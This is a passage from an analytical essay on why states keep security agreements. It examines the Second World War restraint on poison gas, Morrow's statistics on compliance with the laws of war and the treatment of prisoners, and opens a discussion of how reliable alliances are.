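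Government borrowing is a promising place to look because lenders who fear default charge higher interest. Reputation can matter even where courts cannot help. Downs and Jones cite William English's research on American states that agreed to repay foreign creditors in the 1840s although the creditors could not sue them in federal court. Michael Tomz's *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007) examines sovereign debt across three centuries, and Blandford notes that Brewster draws on it to argue that one government can often change a state's reputation. Lenders' views of repayment do not by themselves show whether a default harms a state's name in arms control, or whether breaking an arms treaty harms its name with lenders. To test the second link, researchers would need to compare borrowing costs before and after a state broke an arms treaty, while allowing for the higher risk of war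 or sanctions, which would also worry lenders.

An experiment could isolate the belief better. Researchers could give officials from several countries the same description of a foreign state, tell a randomly chosen group that it had broken a trade agreement, vary the reason given for the breach, and ask all the officials how likely the state was to keep an arms treaty. If trust fell whatever the reason, that would support Guzman. If trust fell only when the same pressures could affect both agreements, that would support Downs and Jones.

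## Why poison gas was not used between the main European enemies in the Second World War

A war for survival should show whether reciprocity can be the main reason states keep security agreements when the stakes are highest. The main European enemies of the Second World War abandoned most limits on how they fought, and had little future cooperation with each other to protect. They also held large stocks of poison gas. Yet Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union did not use it on each other's armies or cities, although Germany murdered Jews and other prisoners with gas in its camps.

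### A ban that became a promise not to strike first

Governments signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June 1925, seven years after the First World War, in which both sides had used gas heavily. It prohibited the use in war of poisonous gases and bacteriological methods. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) quotes the text as binding the parties only "as between themselves", so the ban did not apply to their conduct towards states outside it. States could still develop, make and stockpile the weapons, and the Protocol provided no means of verification, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research organisation, explains in *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous*.

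Several governments narrowed the ban further through reservations, which are statements limiting what a state accepts when it joins a treaty. France's reservation, as NTI summarises it, released France from the ban towards any enemy whose forces or allies did not observe it. The Soviet Union and Britain also reserved the right to reply in kind. These states had in effect promised only not to use gas first. Their reservations made the ban reciprocal, and a state attacked with gas could respond at once, without the notice and three-month wait that the Vienna Convention later required for suspending a treaty.

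Germany and Italy ratified the Protocol without reservations. The United States and Japan signed it but had not ratified it when the war began. The Protocol therefore applied between Germany and Britain, and between Germany and the Soviet Union, but not between Germany and the United States.

In wartime documents, "retaliation" means any gas attack made in response to another, even a matching one, which is really reciprocity. But both sides threatened to answer a gas attack on soldiers by gassing cities, which would have gone well beyond reciprocity.

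### The stockpiles

The fullest account of the arsenals is *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), which Julian Perry Robinson wrote for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In 1939 each of the main enemies suspected the others of being ready to start a gas war, but none was. Their suspicions led them to build up stocks for retaliation, and by 1941 or 1942 they had enough to strike first.

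| State | Gas accumulated during the war (tons) | Means of delivery |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 135,000 | Aircraft bombs, artillery and mortar shells |
| Germany | About 70,000 | Aircraft bombs, artillery shells |
| Britain | 35,000 to 40,000 | Aircraft spray tanks and bombs, artillery shells |
| Soviet Union | No reliable total | Aircraft bombs and spray tanks, shells, land mines, sprayers mounted on vehicles |
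| Japan | 7,500 | Limited battlefield weapons |

SIPRI estimated the lower British figure from records of post-war dumping. The higher one comes from the historian Barton Bernstein's article *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (American Heritage, 1985). All the totals measure chemicals rather than weapons ready to fire. Germany stored much of its gas in bulk, and late in the war it ran short of shell casings.

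German intelligence believed that Soviet factories made at least 8,000 tons of poison gas a month, which was probably far too high. Fedorov (1994), in *Chemical Weapons in Russia*, gives the yearly capacity of one of the main plants, at Chapayevsk on the Volga, as 6,000 tonnes of mustard gas, 4,000 of lewisite and 2,600 of phosgene. Matching the German estimate would have taken between seven and eight plants of that size running at full capacity. Fedorov describes old equipment that often worked badly, although several other plants also made mustard gas.

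By 1944 the Allies had planned their response to any German use of gas in Normandy. Within 48 hours they would launch two raids on German cities, each with 400 bombers carrying only gas.

### Close calls in Europe

In the summer of 1940, when Britain expected a German invasion, Sir John Dill, the head of the British army, made one of the first serious proposals to break the promise when he suggested using gas against it. The Herald's *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay* quotes the objections. The Director of Home Defence argued from reputation that Britain would throw away "the incalculable moral advantage of keeping our pledges". He also argued from reciprocity, warning that German retaliation would be very serious on a crowded island. Major General Henderson, Dill's chief of staff, wrote that some people would begin to wonder "whether it really mattered which side won". The prime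 minister, Winston Churchill, supported Dill's proposal.

Britain had little more than 1,000 tons of mustard gas at the time, but SIPRI judges that this would have been enough against the first wave of a German landing. Bombers fitted with spray tanks would have spread it over the beaches. Germany could have replied with four times as many bombers. But the threat of a reply was weaker than it later became, because British civilians had gas masks and Germany had to consider that gassing them might bring the United States into the war. Defeat would also have been worse for Britain than a gas attack. The invasion never came, and by late September Churchill had settled on a different rule, which the Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) records: "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply".

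Churchill at first said little about gas in public, because he feared that Germany would take a warning as a sign that Britain was about to use it. He changed course after corresponding with Stalin in March 1942 about a possible German gas attack on the Soviet Union. In May he announced that Britain would treat such an attack "exactly as if it were used against ourselves" and would answer with gas on military targets across Germany.

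The US secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had argued against any public statement because he thought that fear of retaliation was the only deterrent and that the United States should quietly build up its stocks. But in June 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt warned Japan that if it kept using gas against China, the United States would reply "in kind and in full measure". When Churchill repeated his own warning in April 1943, Roosevelt saw no useful purpose in adding to it, as *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (Dunn, 1943) records. Two months later, after more reports of Axis preparations, he promised that the United States would never use gas first and would retaliate if it was used against any ally. The United States had now publicly accepted much the same limit as Britain, without ratifying the Protocol.

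These warnings extended reciprocity to allies that might not have been able to retaliate effectively themselves. They were also harder to believe, because Britain would have to risk gas attacks on London for the sake of Russian soldiers. The German government denounced Churchill's threat but said that its own pledge still held. That does not prove the warning worked, since the German army had other reasons to avoid gas in Russia. General Ochsner, who commanded Germany's chemical troops, wrote after the war that gas would have slowed the armoured advance and overloaded its supply lines.

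Germany's leaders did not know that they also had an advantage in nerve agents. German chemists had discovered tabun and sarin, which were far deadlier than mustard gas, and the Allies had nothing like them. But German experts believed that the Allies must have nerve agents too. When American publications stopped mentioning research on insecticides, which are chemically related to nerve agents, the Germans reportedly took the silence as a sign that the Americans had discovered them. In fact the Americans were hiding their work on DDT. The Allies had no confirmed intelligence of the German discovery until they captured tabun weapons in April 1945. Germany was therefore deterred partly by Allied weapons that did not exist, because a state is restrained by the retaliation it expects, even if its enemy cannot carry it out.

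The Normandy landings of June 1944 gave Germany its best opportunity to use gas. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground forces, later wrote that even a light sprinkling of gas on Omaha Beach "would have cost us our footing there". Ochsner also thought gas had a good chance of success. But the Allies controlled the air, and Germany had too few gas masks for its civilians. About 25 million Germans still had no protection in 1945. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, testified at Nuremberg that sensible army officers considered gas "utterly insane" for this reason. The army was also short of protective equipment and relied increasingly on horses, for which it could not make enough gas masks.

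A mistake could also have started a gas war. In October 1943 a British raid on Kassel killed more than 5,000 people, mostly through carbon monoxide poisoning and lack of oxygen. The colours of the bodies made the Germans suspect poison gas, and they had begun preparing to retaliate when doctors established the real cause. In December a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari released mustard gas from a damaged Allied ship. Richard Overy notes in *Holding Their Breath* (EuropeNow, 2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's history of Allied gas policy, that the Western Allies went to great lengths to conceal what had happened. If the enemy discovered gas stocked for retaliation, they might expect a gas attack and strike first.

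Both sides accepted military disadvantages to avoid starting gas warfare through a misunderstanding. Germany kept its gas weapons inside its own borders so that no desperate commander could use them without permission, although this would have delayed its response to a gas attack. Early in the German invasion, Soviet chemical units reportedly were not allowed to lay smoke screens, in case Germany claimed that they had used gas.

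In July 1944, Churchill came close to abandoning the rule against using gas. Germany had begun launching V-1 flying bombs at Britain in June, killing 2,700 people in the first assault. Churchill asked his military advisers for "a cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would help Britain. He said he would use it only if it was a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year. In *Churchill and Gas Warfare*, the British politician Julian Lewis (2013) quotes the minute of 6 July, in which Churchill wrote that the Germans had held back only because "they fear the retaliation". Churchill concluded that gas would hurt Germany more than Britain, so Britain should want to use it.

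The chiefs of staff answered on 26 July, entirely on military grounds. They argued that gas would not be decisive and would take aircraft away from more effective bombing. They also argued that Germany would probably retaliate against England, and perhaps elsewhere in Europe or against Allied prisoners. Churchill was unconvinced but gave way. Their advice is some of the best evidence for reciprocity, because they gave it in secret and had no need to sound law-abiding. But they also cited the low military value of gas, so the advice cannot show that fear of retaliation alone would have been enough.

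In the repeated game, cooperation breaks down once both players know which round is the last. By late 1944 Germany's leaders could see that defeat was near, and some of them wanted to use gas. Speer named Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann, and said he had diverted raw materials from the gas factories to stop them. He was on trial for his life when he said this, so he had reason to exaggerate his part. Hitler suggested at a military conference that gas might halt the Soviet advance, but dropped the subject when nobody supported him. After the Allies bombed Dresden in February 1945, Goebbels demanded the use of nerve gas against the British. Some historians think Hitler authorised gas in the last months, while others think he refused throughout. Reciprocity may help explain the restraint even at this stage, because officers and officials who expected to live in Germany after the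 war had more to fear from retaliation than leaders who did not expect to survive defeat.

### Victims who could not reply

Italy and Japan both used gas in the same period, against enemies that could not retaliate with it. Italy had ratified the Protocol in 1928, and Ethiopia joined a month before the first reports of Italian gas attacks in the war of 1935–36. Italy was therefore breaking a promise to a fellow party. Japan had made no such promise to China, and used gas routinely during the invasion it began in 1937, with the approval of the army's general staff.

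| Possible user and target | Protocol in force between them? | Could the target side reply in kind? | Gas used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Yes | No | Yes, on a substantial scale |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | No | No | Yes, repeatedly |
| Germany against Britain, 1939–45 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germany against the United States, 1941–45 | No | Yes | No |
| Japan against the United States, 1941–45 | No | Yes | Only in isolated local incidents |
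| United States against Japan, mid-1945 | No | Barely | No |

In the first five rows, the ability to retaliate predicts whether gas was used, but the treaty does not. Five comparisons are too few to be conclusive, and the cases differ in other ways, including the racism with which Italy and Japan regarded their victims. But comparing Japan's conduct towards China and the United States is especially useful because the same army, with the same weapons and attitudes, fought both. Japanese soldiers threw hydrogen cyanide grenades at Americans on Guadalcanal in January 1943, apparently on a local commander's orders. In February 1944 the Japanese government declared that it would not use gas as long as its enemies also refrained. That summer it withdrew its gas weapons from forward areas to prevent another incident like the one on Guadalcanal.

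Roosevelt's threat to retaliate on China's behalf was much less effective. Japan went on using gas there after 1942, and two American officers examined casualties near Hengyang in June 1944, yet the United States did not respond. According to American Heritage, Roosevelt and his advisers correctly believed that local commanders had decided on the attacks. SIPRI's account of the Japanese general staff's role suggests that this view was too generous, though it suited a government that did not want a gas war.

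### Chicken instead of the prisoner's dilemma

Roosevelt's failure to respond is easier to understand if gas warfare was a game of Chicken rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. Each would like the other to swerve, but both would rather swerve than crash. For gas, this would mean that being the only victim is bad, but a war in which both sides use it is worse.

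To turn the earlier prisoner's dilemma into Chicken, swap the two lowest payoffs, so that a lone victim gets 1 and mutual gas use gives each side 0:

| | B holds back | B uses gas |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A uses gas** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The first number in each pair is A's payoff. If A expects B to hold back and never retaliate, A does best by using gas, as Italy did in Ethiopia. If A expects B to use gas whatever happens, A does best by holding back, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would do best by using gas in this second case as well.

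Suspicion is therefore less dangerous in Chicken than in a prisoner's dilemma. In 1939 each side wrongly believed that the other was ready to start a gas war. In a prisoner's dilemma, that belief gives both sides a reason to use gas at once, but in Chicken it gives them a reason to be careful.

However, the threat to reply is harder to believe. A victim that matches the breach gains in the prisoner's dilemma but loses in Chicken, where its payoff falls from 1 to 0. If the gas war would then go on for ever, a purely self-interested victim would put up with the attacks. A reply makes sense only if it leads the attacker to stop. Suppose one period of mutual gas use would restore restraint. The victim then gets 0 now and 3 in every later period, instead of 1 for ever. With δ as the discount factor, it will reply if

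3δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1 / (1 − δ),

or δ ≥ 1/3. Even a fairly impatient government would reply on those terms, but it has to believe that the gas war can be stopped.

If a state believes the threat of retaliation, a short punishment deters it more strongly than in the prisoner's dilemma. A state that uses gas gets 5 in the first period and 0 in the second, when its victim retaliates, and then both return to restraint. If it holds back, it gets 3 in both periods. It therefore holds back if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3, whereas the prisoner's dilemma required δ = 1.

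If the choice to use gas was a game of Chicken, governments had to put much of their effort into making the threat of retaliation believable. Churchill and Roosevelt announced in advance that they would retaliate, which made it more embarrassing not to follow through, and the Allied air forces kept detailed plans ready. Victims would also have been tempted to ignore small attacks. SIPRI reports that Japan was prepared to overlook small-scale Allied use of gas to avoid a general gas war, and the United States did not retaliate for the grenades on Guadalcanal. A state in a prisoner's dilemma would have had no reason to overlook such attacks.

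Morrow (2009), in *Modeling Minutia*, a set of formal models of the laws of war, suggests that chemical weapons could be a case of Chicken. He is writing about individual soldiers, who may prefer a small risk of a gas attack to the certainty of regular gas use by both sides. Governments may rank these outcomes differently. If German gas had driven the Allies off the Normandy beaches, being the only victim might well have been worse for them than a gas war. Chicken therefore fits minor attacks better than decisive ones, against which a threat to retaliate was more credible.

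### The Pacific in 1945

The United States had the least to fear from retaliation, and its army came closest to recommending the use of gas. Major General William Porter, the head of the Chemical Warfare Service, asked to use it in December 1943, after American forces had suffered more than 3,400 casualties in four days at the battle of Tarawa. He argued that American air superiority ruled out Japanese reprisals. Major General Thomas Handy, of the army's Operations Division, replied that using gas in the Pacific might give Germany an excuse to use it against the coming landings in France.

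That protection ended when Germany surrendered in May 1945. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, proposed using gas against the last pockets of Japanese resistance, many of them in caves. General Douglas MacArthur saw no reason not to use it on Japan itself. In June the Operations Division advised that gas would save American lives and that Japan could retaliate only to a limited extent, mainly against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea. By then 40 per cent of respondents in one American poll favoured using gas if it would reduce American casualties.

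Reciprocity alone would have led the United States to use gas at this point, unless its leaders overestimated Japan's ability to retaliate. The sources disagree about whether they did. American Heritage says army planners knew that Japan had made very little gas, while SIPRI says American intelligence still thought in July that Japan could carry out a large gas campaign.

Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, objected to the proposal on moral grounds and reminded Marshall of Roosevelt's public pledge. The air force calculated that it would need 1,139,000 chemical bombs for the first month but had only 248,000 in the Pacific. Making up the shortage of gas supplies would have taken about 48 shiploads. Marshall apparently never put the proposal to President Harry Truman, and the war ended in August, before the invasion planned for November. The United States therefore went only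 three months without the threat of German retaliation, too short a time to show whether moral objections or Roosevelt's pledge would have lasted through a bloody invasion.

### Other explanations

Jeffrey Legro, an American political scientist, argues in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) that restraint depended largely on the culture of military organisations. Armies that disliked gas did not prepare for it, so they had neither the plans nor the desire to use it. In an earlier study of American policy, which SIPRI cites, Frederic Brown similarly concluded that the armed forces' failure to accept gas as a normal weapon mattered more than fear of retaliation.

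This explains why gas stocks were so small in 1939 and why most German generals took no interest in gas. It explains less well why Dill, Marshall and MacArthur, who were senior soldiers, wanted to use it. It also can't easily explain why Japan, whose officers were also unenthusiastic about gas, used it against the Chinese but not against the Americans.

Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), emphasises the stigma on gas, which made it seem illegitimate in a way that high explosives did not. Roosevelt, Leahy and Henderson plainly felt this stigma. It also helps explain why the decision rested with presidents and prime ministers and why American planners hesitated even to ask Roosevelt. But Churchill compared the change in moral attitudes to fashions in women's skirts, and his chiefs did not rely on moral arguments to stop him. Italy's use of gas also counts against Price's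 explanation, though perhaps less than it seems to, because the Protocol referred to the opinion of "the civilized world" and European governments often denied colonised peoples the protections they gave each other. Japan's restraint is harder to explain by stigma, because according to SIPRI Japan did not share the West's revulsion against gas, yet it still held back against the United States.

Low military value explains many of the less prominent decisions not to use gas. Gas depended on the weather, slowed an advance and burdened supply lines. In the Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Chemical Warfare* (1941), the British Naval Staff saw no need for it between ships at sea. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the US Navy, thought high explosive more effective, weight for weight. This explanation fits Germany's fast campaigns of 1939–41 well and partly accounts for the British chiefs' answer in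 1944. It fails where gas looked most useful, on the English beaches in 1940, in Normandy in 1944 and against the Japanese caves. Bernstein, in *Poison Gas*, suggests that Marshall and MacArthur worried less about the practical difficulties because they planned to drop gas from the air well before their troops attacked.

The economist Thomas Schelling's explanation complements reciprocity more than it competes with it. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he argued that enemies who cannot negotiate need limits that both will recognise. "No gas" is such a limit, whereas "some gas" would leave each side to guess how much, where and against whom. The enemies' behaviour fits this well. Neither side used even irritant shells in France, although both had large numbers and knew they worked against tanks. American troops were willing to throw irritant grenades at French civilians but not at German soldiers,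 who might have taken them for the start of a gas war. White phosphorus caused trouble because it was not clearly inside or outside the limit. Shortly before the Normandy landings, the British chiefs worried that using it against troops, and not just for smoke, might break the Protocol and provoke a German gas attack.

A clear limit does not give anyone a reason to respect it, and Italy and Japan used gas where nobody could retaliate. But the clarity of the limit on gas helps explain a puzzle that Overy raises: why fear of retaliation did not also prevent the bombing of cities. Each side could attack the other with either bombs or gas. However, a bomb aimed at a factory might hit the houses around it, and the victim could not tell an accident from a change of policy. Governments also thought that bombing would help them win, so they had more reason to exploit this doubt. There was seldom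 much doubt about whether a gas attack had broken the limit, and most commanders expected to gain less from using gas.

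## Prisoners of war and the wider record of reciprocity in wartime

Governments found gas unusually easy to control, because soldiers could not use it until their commanders issued it. The treatment of prisoners is harder to control, because any soldier with a rifle can kill a man who is trying to surrender, and neither government may ever learn exactly what happened. But each side usually holds some of the other's soldiers, so each can retaliate in kind if its own are mistreated.

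The broadest study of such rules is *Order within Anarchy* (2014) by Morrow, the American political scientist who suggested that gas warfare might be a game of Chicken. It covers wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion, which began in 1899, to the 1991 Gulf War. Morrow presented most of its statistics earlier, in draft chapters for IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a seminar series at New York University. The book's final figures may differ slightly from those in the drafts.

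### How Morrow measured compliance

Morrow split each war into pairs of enemies that fought each other, counting states under a single command as one. For each pair, he and his assistants judged how each side treated the other in nine areas: aerial bombing, ceasefires, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners, the wounded and declarations of war. French treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is a separate case from German treatment of French prisoners.

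They scored the seriousness and frequency of violations from 1 to 4 and multiplied the two. A score of 12 is worse than a score of 6 but not necessarily twice as bad, so Morrow grouped the scores into four levels. Full compliance means no reported violations. High compliance allows minor violations or rare major ones. Low compliance means major violations were common, and noncompliance means the side ignored the rule altogether.

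Morrow analysed declarations of war separately, because they come only at the start of a war and leave nothing to reciprocate. In the other eight areas he had evidence for 947 cases. Compliance was full in 41 per cent of them, high in 32 per cent and low in 21 per cent, and 6 per cent were noncompliant.

### Did enemies behave alike?

Morrow could compare the two sides in 1,066 cases, some of which used a default score for a side that left no evidence. Both sides were at the same level in 54 per cent of these cases and within one level of each other in 93 per cent. If their conduct had been unrelated, about 33 per cent would have matched.

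Some of the matching is not due to reciprocity. In most wars neither side used gas, for example, and many of those governments may never have considered it. Morrow therefore used regressions that control for the area of law, the intensity of the war and the balance of power. Because each side's conduct may affect the other's, a simple regression would exaggerate the link. To correct for this, he also used a method that replaces the enemy's actual conduct with a prediction from other variables.

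The two sides' compliance remained linked. In the version of the analysis that gives most weight to well-documented cases, reported by Morrow (2016), each extra point in the enemy's compliance score went with about a third of a point more in a state's own score, or about two-thirds of a point where both sides had ratified the latest treaty. Joint ratification also made full compliance somewhat more likely, as one would expect if a stronger threat of reciprocity deters violations.

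Ratification affected democracies and non-democracies differently. The table gives Morrow's estimates of how likely each was to commit violations, not counting any response to the enemy's conduct. Higher numbers mean more violations, and a difference of about 1.5 corresponds to one level of compliance.

| | State had not ratified | Only this state had ratified | Both sides had ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
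| Democracy | 0.7 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| Non-democracy | 0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

Democracies showed more restraint in war once they had ratified a treaty on its conduct, even if their enemy had not. Non-democracies showed more restraint only when both they and their enemy had ratified. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of all. Aerial bombing explains about a third of that poor record, because no treaty governed it and democracies carried out most of the large campaigns.

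Reciprocity was weakest against the worst conduct. In the 60 cases of noncompliance, the enemy behaved equally badly in only 12 and was rated fully or highly compliant in 24, although default scores may account for some of those. In the most lopsided cases, many of the victims had little means of retaliating in kind. North Korea, for example, could not bomb American cities. Morrow found only about seven cases in which a side chose restraint despite frequent major violations, most of them involving enemy wounded.

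### Expectations and noise

The area of law had the largest effect on compliance. States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons, followed in order by those on ceasefires, conduct at sea, aerial bombing, cultural property, the wounded, prisoners and civilians. The best and worst areas differed by about one level of compliance. When both sides had ratified a treaty, an enemy's shift from full compliance to noncompliance lowered a state's own compliance by about as much.

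In the IILJ draft, Morrow explains the order by who can break each rule. A government controls its gas, but pilots, ship captains and local commanders can break the rules on bombing, war at sea and ceasefires, and any armed soldier can kill a prisoner or rob a civilian. Violations by individuals create noise, meaning uncertainty about whether the enemy's government intended them.

A government cannot always tell whether the enemy meant to break an agreement, so it is hard to know when to respond. Morrow (2001), in *The Institutional Features of the Prisoners of War Treaties*, notes that American submarines sank Japanese ships carrying American prisoners, so even the deaths of prisoners did not always show what their captors intended. Responding to every incident may start a feud that neither side wants, but responding to none gives the enemy no reason to control its troops. Morrow proposes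 that both sides agree on a clear standard, overlook small breaches and respond to large ones. Because some breaches then go unpunished, the responses have to be harsher to deter as much. Each army should also punish its own offenders, because it can find the witnesses and the enemy will not mistake the punishment for a new attack.

Treaties help by telling soldiers what to expect. In Morrow's model of the battlefield, a soldier almost never meets the same enemy twice, so he cannot reward or punish him later. He can only guess what the man in front of him will do. Suppose each soldier gets 0 if both obey the rules and −1 if both break them, while one who obeys against an enemy who doesn't gets −5. A decent soldier would hate to attack an enemy who was obeying the rules, so doing so gives him −2. If he thinks the enemy will break the rules with probability q, obeying gives him −5q on average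 and breaking them gives him −2(1 − q) − q. He will break them if

−2(1 − q) − q > −5q,

or q > 1/3. He would never start the killing against an enemy he trusted, but will join in once he expects more than a third of enemy soldiers to do it. If enough soldiers on both sides reason like this, their fears come true.

Morrow gives two examples from the Second World War. On the river Roer in Germany, an American medic put on his Red Cross bib and let the Germans see him. All but one of them held their fire while he brought back a wounded man in a wheelbarrow. On the Pacific island of Peleliu, another American medic carried a carbine and refused to wear the red cross because he expected the Japanese to aim at it.

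### Quick responses within one area

Morrow estimates that after one side's first violation in an area, the other had about a five-in-six chance of committing one there within five days. In repeated-game terms, the detection lag was usually short. The dates do not prove that the second violation was a response, however, because both armies face the same temptations in the first battles of a war.

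Violations also tended to start early. The daily risk of a first violation fell by more than half within a month and to about an eighth of its starting level within a year. Morrow's model predicted that late first violations would come mostly from a side that was close to victory and therefore near the end of the war. Yet he found only nine cases in which serious violations began after a year or more of war, and the violator was not clearly winning in any of them. Only Serbia was clearly losing when, in 1915, it marched about 40,000 Austro-Hungarian prisoners across the Albanian mountains.

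States did not generally answer a violation in one area with a violation in another. A breach of the rules on prisoners, for example, did not usually lead the other side to attack civilians. Morrow tested 28 combinations of areas and found about as many statistically significant links as chance would produce. But a state that behaved worse than expected in one area often did so in others too. This is some evidence against Downs and Jones's view that others should judge a state separately in each area, although it comes only from states already at war.

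### The shackling dispute, 1942–43

Reciprocity can also turn a disagreement about the rules into a series of reprisals. In August 1942 a mainly Canadian force raided the French port of Dieppe with orders to tie up captured Germans to stop them destroying documents. The raid failed and the Germans found the orders, according to Legion Magazine. Time's *Men in Manacles* reports that British commandos tied up five Germans on the Channel island of Sark in October. Germany then announced that it would shackle 1,376 Allied prisoners, most of them Canadians captured at Dieppe, according to the Prisoners of War Museum's *Prisoners bound as a result of the Dieppe Raid*.

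Britain argued that soldiers could treat a prisoner differently in the middle of a battle than in a camp, and that the Geneva Convention forbade reprisals against prisoners, according to a statement in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers. Britain nevertheless carried out its own reprisal at noon on 10 October, when guards handcuffed 107 German officers and 1,269 men, according to *Nazi Prisoners Shackled* in the same archive.

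Each government thought the other had broken the rules first. Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, observes that unclear rules can destroy cooperation that benefits both sides. Britain offered to unshackle its prisoners if Germany did the same, but Germany had not replied by 19 October (IBCC Digital Archive, *British prisoners in chains*, 1942).

Canada stopped shackling prisoners on 12 December 1942 after Swiss mediation, but Germany took another eleven months. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament in April 1943 that the two sides were still exchanging messages through the Swiss (Hansard, 1943). Meanwhile, German camps relaxed the order until some merely left a pile of shackles in the prisoners' quarters. NZETC's *Prisoners of War*, from New Zealand's official history, describes how German officials hid this from their leaders and Allied governments restricted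 publicity, for fear that Hitler would enforce the order again. In November a Red Cross negotiator obtained an assurance that shackling would end on the 22nd, even if the order formally remained.

Germany did not back down when Britain shackled an equal number of German prisoners, or when Britain stopped first. ICRC's *The Shackling of Prisoners* quotes a historian who credits the Red Cross with ending the reprisals. The relaxation of shackling in the camps suggests that German officials who wanted a way to end it also helped.

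Germany and the Allies found it easier to agree on exchanging sick and wounded prisoners once both sides had enough prisoners to trade. After an exchange collapsed in 1940, Germany insisted on equal numbers. By the spring of 1943 the Allies had captured enough Germans in North Africa to interest Germany in an exchange, and later that year each side returned more than 5,000 people.

### Prisoners on the Eastern Front

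Germany treated Soviet prisoners far worse than western ones. According to figures from Morrow's book, reported in Chilton's review *Gaming the Laws of War*, about 100,000 western prisoners died in German camps, or 4 per cent, compared with more than 3 million Soviet prisoners, or 57 per cent.

Morrow's theory would explain the treatment of prisoners by whether both sides had ratified a treaty on it. Germany and the western powers had ratified the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners, but the Soviet Union had refused to sign it, partly because it let captors treat officers and ordinary soldiers differently. Neither Germany nor the Soviet Union could therefore expect the other to follow it.

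This can only be part of the explanation. The IILJ draft dates Germany's first violation against Soviet prisoners to 22 June 1941, the first day of the invasion, so Germany could hardly have been responding to Soviet mistreatment of German prisoners. Nazi leaders saw the war as a racial and ideological struggle and expected to win it quickly. They had little interest in showing long-term restraint in return for Soviet restraint, and Soviet ratification might not have changed that.

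Once the killing of prisoners began, soldiers on both sides expected more of it. Morrow quotes a German soldier who watched the SS massacre nearly 300 Soviet prisoners and realised that German prisoners would suffer the same treatment. Soldiers who expect to die in captivity fight on, which makes their enemies less willing to accept a surrender. Some governments may want their soldiers to fear capture. If a state mistreats prisoners to create that fear, the threat of retaliation cannot deter it, because retaliation would make its troops more afraid to surrender.

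### Chilton's criticisms

Chilton, an American law professor, admires Morrow's study but finds its tests hard to follow. The theory chapter ends with seven hypotheses, the main statistical chapter asks six questions, and the technical version asks five. Morrow also begins his results with democracies and non-democracies, although his theory makes no prediction about them, so his findings on democracy are better treated as patterns in the data than as successful predictions. The main finding on reciprocity is better supported, since it holds under two statistical methods and three ways of handling weak evidence.

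Ratification is harder to interpret because states choose whether to ratify. Those that ratify may be the ones that already intended to comply as long as their enemies did, which would explain both their restraint and their stronger responses. Morrow largely accepts this, since in his theory ratification helps screen out states that do not intend to comply. Chilton concludes that pressing reluctant states to join a treaty would make ratification less informative.

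In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, Chilton used a survey experiment to test whether public opinion creates pressure to obey the laws of war. The results gave qualified support to the idea that democracies comply when they expect reciprocity. But survey respondents do not face the decisions that a wartime government does.

Morrow himself points out another weakness. Each score covers a side's conduct over the whole war, so apart from the dates of first violations, the data cannot show who was responding to whom. Hatred built up over a long war, for example, could make both armies more brutal, and this could look like reciprocity. The shackling dispute is useful because it shows the order in which each side acted.

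Chilton also doubts that the findings will apply to future wars. Nearly every state has joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions, so membership no longer distinguishes the states that intend to comply. Most wars are also now fought within states. The first objection applies less to a new treaty between a few powers, because their decision to join would be recent and deliberate.

### Reciprocity after the law dropped it

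The 1949 Geneva Conventions protect prisoners "in all circumstances", but Peeler's *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* argues that governments still think in terms of reciprocity. It distinguishes legal reciprocity, which states write into a treaty, from strategic reciprocity, which they use as a policy whether or not a treaty provides for it.

Peeler's main evidence comes from the United States. In Vietnam, the United States was worried about Americans in enemy hands, so it gave captured Viet Cong fighters prisoner-of-war status even though the Viet Cong did not follow the Geneva Conventions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it refused that status to Taliban and al-Qaeda detainees. Peeler attributes the difference to how many Americans the enemy held or might capture. The contrast fits strategic reciprocity, but officials after 2001 were also under intense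 pressure to obtain intelligence, and some had long opposed giving prisoner-of-war status to fighters who ignored the laws of war.

The Vietnam policy was meant to encourage good treatment by offering it first, and Ukraine has made a similar appeal in its war with Russia. Peeler writes in the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025) that Ukraine presents its treatment of Russian prisoners as proof of its commitment to international norms and says it expects the same in return. This shows what Ukraine hopes to gain from its restraint, but not whether Russia has responded.

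## What happens to states that abandon their allies

States have been making and breaking alliances for far longer than they have been signing arms control treaties, so alliances offer the longest record of how breaking a security promise affects a state's later dealings. They also separate reputation from reciprocity better than agreements on gas or prisoners do. An army can answer gas with gas, but a country whose ally stays at home may fall before it can respond in kind, so the ally has more to fear from what other governments will think than from retaliation. The ally can't hide the breach either, because everyone can see right away whether its troops arrive. If reputation is ever a strong reason to keep a security agreement, its effect should be visible in alliances.

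### How often allies fight when called on

The first statistical studies, in the 1980s, measured how often states joined their allies' wars. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, gives the rates they found as 27 and 23 per cent. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, objected that many of the allies that stayed out had never promised to fight, since some treaties apply only against a particular enemy or in one region, and others require only neutrality. They compared each state's conduct with what its treaty required and found that states had kept their promises 74.5 per cent of the time.

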